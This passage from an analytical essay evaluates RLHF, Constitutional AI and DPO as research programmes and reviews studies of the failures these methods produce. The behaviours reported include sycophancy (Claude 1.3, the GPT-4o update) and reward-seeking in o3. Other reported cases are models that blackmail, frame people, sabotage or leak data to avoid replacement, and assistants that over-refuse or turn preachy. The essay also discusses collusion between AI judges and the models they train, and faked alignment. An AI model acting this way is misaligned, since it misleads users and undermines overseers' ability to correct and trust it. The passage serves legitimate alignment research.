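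*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more ordinary situations. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

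To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

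Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers, the assistant repeated users' mistakes about poets less often, but it did so more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributes to it.

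Newer evidence suggests that human judges are less to blame for models' flattery. Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to grade whether each user's claim was valid before looking at which answer people chose. In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. The gap was smaller in two other datasets, and almost zero in one of them. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery, although a model could still learn to agree too often from cases in which the user was right.

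By 2025, OpenAI had plenty of warning. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and three days later it began withdrawing it. At first OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term user feedback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and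 launched the update.

The episode is weaker evidence against RLHF than it may seem. A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another, so the new signal was at best a borderline case of preference optimization. If OpenAI's account is right, the older reward had been limiting sycophancy. But the episode shows that in 2025 a leading developer couldn't predict how a change in feedback would affect its model's tendency to agree with users. OpenAI announced reasonable remedies in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, such as adjusting the training and the system prompt to discourage flattery, but as described they were patches.

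### The mathematics of agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF should make this problem worse. They started from a known result about the standard objective. Perfect training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight, w = e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. High-scoring answers become more common, and a smaller β strengthens the effect.

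Now suppose that a user says something false, such as "Jacob Zuma is still president, isn't he?" Let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues proved that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights among the answers the reference model already gives. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score one point higher, and β is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If agreeing answers score one point lower instead, the rate falls to about 14%. If the reference model never agrees with this claim, the rate stays at zero whatever the scores are.

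When optimization is weak, its effect depends only on the average score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, and agreement increases when it is positive. Under strong optimization, a few extreme scores can determine the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 10. Corrections have the higher average, so weak optimization makes the model more honest. With stronger optimization, at β = 1, the rare 10s get weights of about 22,000, and training makes the model agree more.

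The gap comes from how judges choose when one answer agrees and the other corrects, since comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't create it. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap is positive exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive on average. That average can be negative even when judges usually prefer agreement. If nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, the average log-odds are slightly negative, because the judges' strong dislike of one answer outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

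To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then tested the prediction about direction by splitting the prompts according to the sign of the gap and running best-of-n sampling on each group. Picking from more answers increased agreement where the gap was positive and reduced it where the gap was negative.

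The prediction could have failed, even though picking high-scoring answers might seem certain to increase agreement if agreement scores higher. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on answers that a different model had been told to write, and best-of-n depends on the highest scores rather than the average. The result therefore shows that a measurement that takes fairly little effort can be used to forecast the direction of change. It also suggests why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results, since the same reward model can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others.

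The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues found that a model became more sycophantic overall after PPO training, but they didn't check the two groups of prompts separately. An overall increase is slightly puzzling if most prompts have a negative gap. Large gaps on a minority of prompts or a few extreme scores could explain it, but the experiment doesn't show whether either does.

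The theory also makes strong idealizing assumptions that preference data is unlimited, the reward model can represent any pattern of scores, and training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models have errors unrelated to the judges, and overoptimization could change the predicted effect.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the Zuma example, this penalty is exactly one point, the amount by which agreeing answers lead. They haven't tested how well the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF. Using it would require an automatic detector of agreement with false claims, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's errors, which would be another problem created by the research programme itself.

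### Who gets the credit?

Sycophancy was well known by the time Shapira and colleagues explained it, so their explanation can count in the programme's favour only under Zahar's amendment. The programme meets one of the amendment's conditions, since nobody devised the hard core to explain sycophancy. It may fail the other, because a rival seems to predict some of it. A model that only imitates human text could learn to agree by copying people, which would fit the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found before reinforcement learning began.

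Cotra has the better claim to credit for the general forecast, but it's hard to call her argument a rival programme. Like RLHF's developers, she assumed that training would find behaviour that evaluators approve of, and she doubted only that approval is a reliable sign of what people want. Among the other critics, Sharma and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which trains its own models with human feedback, and Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI. Lakatos credits the theory that implies a fact, not the people who hold it, so these affiliations shouldn't decide which programme gets the credit.

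It seems fairest to give the programme partial credit. The claim that human approval will sometimes reward the wrong thing counts against it, because its hard core includes the claim that comparisons reveal what people want. Explaining such a failure afterwards doesn't turn it into a success, any more than precise measurements of Mercury's orbit rescued Newton's laws. But a general worry about approval gives no reason to expect the same training to make a model less sycophantic on some prompts and more so on others. The mathematics of RLHF does imply this, and the best-of-n test confirmed it, so the programme gets credit for predicting a small novel fact.

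Cotra also made the bolder claim that a model might come to pursue approval itself. Two studies from 2026 bear on this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader favoured one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader supposedly favoured. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, models mathematically how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Both studies concern reinforcement learning in general, so the problem counts against the broad core. The narrow core has this problem only when developers use reinforcement learning to raise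 the score.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when people judge answers to their own prompts than when someone else judges them. A person who believes that Zuma is still president will tend to prefer an answer that agrees, while an independent judge may not share the mistake. If confirmed, this prediction could earn the programme more credit than anything in its record so far, because the finding would be surprising and useful, and the prediction isn't needed to explain existing results.

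Nobody has directly tested whether models become more sycophantic when the people rating the answers also wrote the prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits this idea, since the people pressing the thumbs-up button had written the prompts, but OpenAI changed several things at once. The data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are suggestive at best. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where paid workers chose as if they had written the requests, and slightly negative in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. But across all claims, the gap was larger in Anthropic's data than on Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A proper test would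 have the person who wrote each prompt and an independent judge compare the same pairs of answers, and then train one model on each set of choices.

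## Did AI feedback solve a new problem or move an old one?

If a model picks up its judges' mistakes, one remedy is to change the judge, as AI feedback does. In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to avoid harm without human labels about harm.

Bai and colleagues wanted to fix specific faults in RLHF. Anthropic had trained an earlier assistant by asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two answers, and the workers often picked the equivalent of "I can't answer that". The assistant learned to refuse controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. If Anthropic changed what it wanted from the assistant, it had to collect new labels, and no one could read tens of thousands of labels and work out what standard they implied. The researchers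 also hoped that, in the longer term, models could help people supervise systems too capable for people to check alone.

### How Constitutional AI works

The researchers wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app. The researchers had the model explain what was harmful about its answer and rewrite it. The new answer advised against the hack because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with some ordinary helpful ones.

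So far this is supervised fine-tuning, since nothing has compared two answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model picks between them using one of the principles. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A reward model learns from the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

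The process still relied on human feedback. About 135,000 of the 318,000 comparisons used to train the reward model were human judgments of helpfulness, and the model that rewrote the answers had already been trained with RLHF.

The judge's confidence mattered a lot. If the judge gives A a probability of 80%, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before choosing, it became almost certain every time. A probability of 99% gives a lead of 4.6 points. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which caps the lead at 0.41 points. This helped, but it is a patch, because it discards most of the information in the judge's confidence and no other result follows from it.

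### Do model judges work as well as people?

Crowdworkers compared the finished models, which had 52 billion parameters, and found those trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful ones trained with RLHF. The assistant trained with AI feedback also almost never gave evasive answers.

The comparison gave the new method an advantage, though. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF model had learned from older labels that were collected without that instruction and tended to reward evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the RLHF model's score. A fairer test would have trained that model on human labels collected under the new instruction.

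But the cost of collecting new labels was one of the problems they set out to solve, and the written principles did help with that. When they trained the assistant for too long, it became preachy and added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. This is ordinary overoptimization, with an AI judge instead of a human one. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human judges, the same correction would have required another round of labelling.

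It's less clear that the assistant had learned these particular principles. Using more of them made the rewritten answers more varied but didn't improve their harmlessness scores. The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them. The judge and the assistant may have relied mostly on a general idea of harm they had learned in pretraining, which the constitution prompted them to apply.

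Bai and colleagues also made two forecasts that went beyond their design goals. When they tested models on 438 pairs of answers about helpfulness, honesty and harm, larger models chose the better answer more often. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They also expected that AI labels could replace human ones for helpfulness, though they hadn't tried this.

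In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested something close to both. They used the same method to train small versions of Google's PaLM 2, some on human labels and others on labels from the largest PaLM 2, and had people assess the results.

| What people assessed | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often they beat the fine-tuned baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often it beat the baseline | 64% | 63% |
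| Dialogue on harmful topics: share of harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are within the margin of error, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In the last row, AI labels did better than human labels, which is odd if they are merely a cheap copy.

Larger judges also agreed with people more often about which of two summaries was better. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed 63% of the time, the middle one 74% and the largest 78%. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs. This comparison probably overstates the largest model's agreement a little, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human judge had been confident. Still, both of Bai and colleagues' forecasts held up fairly well.

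### Is the judge just a better teacher?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many of the reported gains may have come from using a stronger model to produce the training data. (A different Sharma led the sycophancy study.) Developers of open models at the time usually trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. The second step changed both the training method and the model supplying the data, so either could have caused the improvement.

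When the researchers copied this recipe with DPO, AI feedback raised the win rate of most models by more than ten percentage points. They then skipped the comparisons and trained the same models to imitate GPT-4's answers, which worked as well or better for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. GPT-4 also judged the final test using the same instructions as for the training pairs, so the test should, if anything, have favoured AI feedback.

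They illustrated a possible reason with a simulation in which a learner chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the learner's around the 40th. Having a judge compare the learner's own answers helps it improve, but less than copying the teacher does, because the learner rarely produces an answer as good as the teacher's for the judge to reward.

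This is a problem for AI feedback in general. RLHF works because people find judging easier than writing. A language model that can judge an answer can usually write one too, and Sharma and colleagues point out that writing may even be cheaper, because a judge must first read two answers. They were careful not to extend their conclusion to human feedback, and they tested only how well models followed instructions, not harmlessness or written principles.

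Their explanation can't account for all of Lee and colleagues' results. When the smallest PaLM 2 judged summaries for a model of the same size, people preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time, almost as often as with the largest judge. In another experiment, a model was trained for helpful dialogue on scores from an exact copy of its starting point, and people preferred the result 66% of the time. (The judge scored single answers from 1 to 10, so this is a borderline case of preference optimization.) Neither case involved a stronger teacher. AI feedback can therefore add something that imitation doesn't, but many of the open models of 2023 and early 2024 are poor evidence of this.

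### A standard that people can read

The better argument for progress is that Constitutional AI uses written principles, so a critic can quote one, object to it and propose a different one. Outsiders couldn't easily tell what preferences InstructGPT had learned from its labelers.

Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles ad hoc and thought that a wider group of people should eventually rewrite them. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a much longer one on 21 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. In the new text, Anthropic keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons, but relies more on explaining its reasons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude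 AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution both to generate training data and to rank answers. The ranking developed directly from the judge in Constitutional AI.

Outsiders can dispute the text only if the developer publishes it. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that the official release followed in January. The published text is more than 35,000 tokens long, so checking it takes time. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so Claude models have now helped write the principles for judging Claude.

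OpenAI's own public document, the Model Spec, relies more on explicit rules. In 2024, OpenAI researchers also introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In Constitutional AI, the judge applies the principles during training and the assistant may never be given them, whereas in deliberative alignment the model that answers the user has to learn the rules and reason about what they require.

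### Do written principles carry over to new cases?

A published standard is much more useful if the model also follows it in situations the developer never trained on. There was little evidence on whether models do this until 2026, when several groups tested it.

The most encouraging results come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research to protect itself or its goal. The model did so in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

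A much smaller dataset worked just as well, even though it looked nothing like the test. Its users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

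Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of the text with an experiment about cheese. They trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. Then they fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the conversations were the same, the written explanations must have determined how each model generalized from them.

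They also tried the approach on scenarios like Anthropic's, where a model might leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. In one model, documents plus example conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, while a method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment cut it to 48%. In a second model, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the first method and to 14% with the deliberative one, but the deliberative method caught up when given enough examples.

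Other results are less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to voyages, either by a fair-minded Charter or for profit. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, the model followed the Charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

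A further test left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the examples. The model followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the Charter. So training on the text carried over to clauses without examples, but not reliably.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a weaker effect still. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs made a difference on questions similar to the stories, but none on average when the model worked as an agent. The stories didn't explain a set of principles, so the result is only weak evidence about constitutions. A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), had more positive results for reinforcement learning itself. It rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements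 outside the training domains.

These experiments suggest that written principles help a model generalize as long as the rest of its training is consistent with them. A biased judge could easily supply the 2% of examples that conflict with those principles.

Much of this success also came from outside preference optimization. Kutasov et al. and Li et al. trained their models mostly on documents and example answers rather than comparisons, and this kind of supervised training falls outside even the broad core. AI feedback deserves some credit for getting developers to write down their standards, but the experiments don't show that training on AI judgments of paired answers against a constitution would generalize in the same way.

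### The same weaknesses with a different judge

The case for calling AI feedback a patch is simple: developers replaced the judge and left the narrow core as it was.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety techniques, including RLHF, AI feedback and debate between models, by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. They found five such conditions for RLHF, and the same five plus one more for AI feedback.

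| Condition | Could RLHF fail? | Could AI feedback fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes |
| Later training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes |
| Judging a task isn't much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes |
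| Good behaviour in training carries over in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes |

Collusion here means that an AI judge and the model it trains work together against the people overseeing them. Human judges can't collude with a model in the same way, so AI feedback introduced this problem.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory and uncertain. They filled some cells by analogy. For example, they expect broad misbehaviour after narrow training to affect AI feedback because its training resembles RLHF's. The number of conditions also doesn't measure how likely or serious each failure is, so six against five doesn't show that AI feedback is more dangerous.

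The two methods also fail in the second row for different reasons, and the difference favours AI feedback. RLHF fails there because people can't judge work far beyond their own abilities, which puts a ceiling on the method. AI feedback fails if a new model is too capable for the previous one to judge. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation might be able to judge the next, and there may be no fixed ceiling.

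Dung and Mai add that, as far as they know, nobody has shown AI feedback to work when the judge is substantially weaker than the model it trains. That may be too strong, since *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) had already studied a related case, in which a weak model learns from some labelled comparisons and then labels the rest. But such experiments can't show whether a weak judge would notice a much more capable model deceiving it.

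An inaccurate judge can still be useful, provided its errors are random. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, yet training on its choices worked. If a judge reverses its choice at random 30% of the time, an answer that should win 73% of comparisons wins 59%. That is still a majority, so with enough comparisons the reward model will rank the answer correctly.

Consistent errors don't average out. In the South Africa example, the Ramaphosa answer led by one point and won 73% of the time. If a judge gives two extra points to any short, confident answer, "Jacob Zuma" leads by one point instead. Ramaphosa then wins only 27% of the time, and adding more labels from that judge makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

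Researchers can cancel some of these biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected model judges' choices, especially those of small models. They asked for each judgement twice, swapping the order, and averaged the results. This works because the swap reverses the bias. It doesn't remove a preference for length or flattery, which stays with the answer wherever it appears. On a fourth dataset, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement once Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

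Model judges also share a more basic fault with people. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people and models both rated answers individually and compared them in pairs, and each group's ratings contradicted its comparisons about 60% of the time. If a judge's preferences depend that much on the form of the question, a single score can't represent them all, and replacing people with models doesn't fix this.

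The hardest errors to find may be those that the judge shares with the model it is training. Kutasov and colleagues seem to have found a case of this in 2026. Selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF gave even worse results than selecting them with a prompted language model. They think the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of how an AI agent should behave in the situations it was judging. A human judge can have the same blind spot, but human blind spots are less likely to be linked to the model's.

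### A verdict on AI feedback

Bai and colleagues designed their method to reduce human labelling, stop evasive answers and make the standard for judging answers readable. It largely succeeded, but under Zahar's amendment these results don't count as novel facts, because the method was designed to produce them.

Their reasoning did have further implications. If models judge answers using general abilities from pretraining, judges should improve as models do, without anyone collecting more labels. Human feedback gives no reason to expect this. Lee and colleagues' experiments with larger judges supported the first prediction, and their results on helpfulness fit the second. Both predictions are modest, and the first extended a trend that Bai and colleagues had already seen, but they still make AI feedback more than an ad hoc fix.

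AI feedback inherited three problems from RLHF: overoptimization, a bias toward longer answers, and the poor fit between preferences and a single score. It added shared blind spots and the risk of collusion. It also raised the new problem of how to write principles that a model will apply sensibly in situations the writers did not foresee. Researchers could not study this problem through labelers' choices, which came with no written principles, and it seems more important than where to cap a judge's confidence.

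Judged by the narrow core, AI feedback is mildly progressive. It solved a real cost problem and yielded two predictions that turned out roughly right. It also moved an older problem. A critic must now ask whether the constitution, rather than labelers' choices, reflects what people want, and whether the judge interprets it correctly. A constitution is easier to debate in public than a set of labels, but the judge's interpretation is harder to check because the judge may share the errors of the model it is judging.

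The broad core changes this verdict less than might be expected. Under it, grading against written rubrics counts toward the programme. Lambert describes such grading as an outgrowth of AI feedback that extends reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. But the best evidence that principles carry over to new cases still comes mainly from supervised training, which falls outside both cores.

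## Did direct preference optimization predict anything new?

Unlike AI feedback, which changes who judges the responses, DPO changes the training step. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wanted to spare developers the hardest part of RLHF, the reinforcement learning stage, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. They proved that, under certain assumptions, minimizing a single loss function on a fixed set of comparisons produces the same model as RLHF. If they were right, whatever follows from the mathematics of RLHF should also be true of DPO, and experiments can check that.

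### How DPO does without a reward model

The derivation starts from the formula for perfect training that Shapira and colleagues later used to study sycophancy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalizer, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean scoring every answer the model could possibly give, so nobody can use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward instead:

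r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

An answer's score is therefore β times its log-ratio (the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the Z terms cancel. Putting what remains into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

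loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Both models can compute these probabilities easily. In the South Africa example with β = 1, suppose training moves the model from answering "Ramaphosa" 50% of the time to 73%. The log-ratio of that answer is log(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, and that of "Zuma" is log(0.27/0.5), or −0.62. The difference is 1, the same lead that the reward model gave earlier, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

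The new step in direct preference optimization was to combine two existing results, the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL-penalized optimum, so that the normalizer disappears. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace both results to the theory of discrete choice, which researchers have used to study, for example, how people choose between means of transport.

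DPO did well in its first tests. In the most controlled one, models continued film reviews, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score for positive tone. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use those scores directly. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

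Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to match RLHF's performance while being simple, stable and computationally light, so under Zahar's amendment none of these properties counts as a novel fact. The theory also didn't predict that DPO would outperform RLHF, because both methods have the same optimum. DPO presumably did better because PPO, the algorithm used in RLHF, fell short of that optimum.

### What the equivalence assumes

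DPO and RLHF lead to the same model only if all of the following hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Both methods reach the exact optimum.
- The comparisons cover the possible answers well enough to settle how each one should score.
- A reward model and a language model learn the same scores from the same comparisons.

None of these is strictly true. Zeng and colleagues note, for instance, that calculating the optimum exactly requires knowing every available option. That is reasonable for a commuter choosing between a bus and a train, but a language model can write more answers than any dataset could contain. The equivalence can still be useful if it is roughly right. To pass Lakatos's test, it must have led researchers to expect something they hadn't designed DPO to do.

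### Scores for single words

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) drew two such consequences in *From r to Q*. People choose between whole answers, but a model writes one token at a time. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and *From r to Q* proved that each token's log-ratio can be read as a measure of how much that token improves the total reward the model can expect. DPO might therefore learn which words made an answer good or bad, which is called credit assignment in reinforcement learning, from judgments of whole answers alone.

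"From r to Q*: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Q-Function" tests whether a model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons of whole responses, can identify the specific words that make a response worse. The example is a Reddit post by someone who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 in a job interview. One summary correctly gave the offer as 38,000. A second changed the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token scores picked out the two false details and hardly changed for the other words.

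This illustration is striking, but it was assessed by eye on a few examples. The theorem implies that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, sensible or not, so it shows that DPO can assign credit correctly but doesn't show that it will.

The second consequence was easier to measure. If the theory is right, searching for the answer to which a DPO model assigns the highest probability amounts to searching for the one with the highest reward, after allowing for the KL penalty. The test used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five partial answers raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries by 10% to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries extremely long and worse, which looks like overoptimization.

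Both consequences follow from the theory and played no part in DPO's design, so they count as predictions in Lakatos's sense, though modest ones. Beam search may also improve models that have had no preference training, so its gains with DPO models are, on their own, weak evidence that it was searching for reward.

### When the judges all agree

Azar, Rowland and colleagues made a more worrying prediction in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their argument that removing the reward model also removes a constraint on training, so a DPO model may stray much too far from the reference model and settle on a single answer.

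The problem arises when judges are unanimous or nearly so. If every judge chooses Ramaphosa over Zuma, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, without ever reaching a minimum. The probability of "Zuma" therefore goes to zero whatever the value of β. In theory a reward model has the same flaw, since unanimous choices imply an infinite gap in scores. But in practice a trained reward model gives a finite gap, so the KL penalty can limit how far the language model changes.

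Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the probability that judges prefer an answer. A probability can't exceed one, so unanimity can't produce an unlimited reward. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the resulting loss:

IPO loss = (β · gap − 1/2)²

The gap is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. When the judges are unanimous, training stops at a gap of 1/(2β). The table shows where perfect training would end if the reference model gave each answer half the time.

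| How often judges choose "Ramaphosa" | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 52% | 56% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

The two methods don't use β on the same scale, so the most important row is the last, where a tenfold stronger penalty has no effect on DPO. This could happen often, because every pair looks unanimous in a dataset with one judgement per pair. A large model partly avoids the problem by learning from many similar pairs on which judges disagreed.

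Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a small artificial problem, where DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. That was a fair check of the mathematics, but it didn't show that this overfitting matters for language models.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ended the first DPO paper by asking how overoptimization would appear in a method with no separate reward model. They had noticed a slight drop in quality late in training and wondered whether this was an example. They made no prediction, although their theory suggested one. If DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF, it should also inherit the errors in a reward inferred from limited comparisons.

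In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and co-authors looked for the effect. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the models moved away from the reference model, quality rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. When the penalty was weak, most models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

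A simple quadratic in the same measure of distance fitted these results about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula, so the resemblance to RLHF's curve is weak evidence that the cause is the same.

The researchers suggested a different cause. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers that appear in the comparisons, so it doesn't determine the rest of the model's behaviour. If one judge prefers "Ramaphosa" to "Zuma" and another prefers the reverse, the loss is as low as possible when the model gives each answer half the time, but it is just as low when the model gives each of them one time in a thousand and otherwise says "Nelson Mandela". When the researchers trained small models on a single comparison in an artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

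This explanation came after overoptimization had been observed. A researcher who trusted the equivalence could have predicted some overoptimization, but nobody seems to have derived that prediction beforehand, and the proposed cause depends on the equivalence being incomplete.

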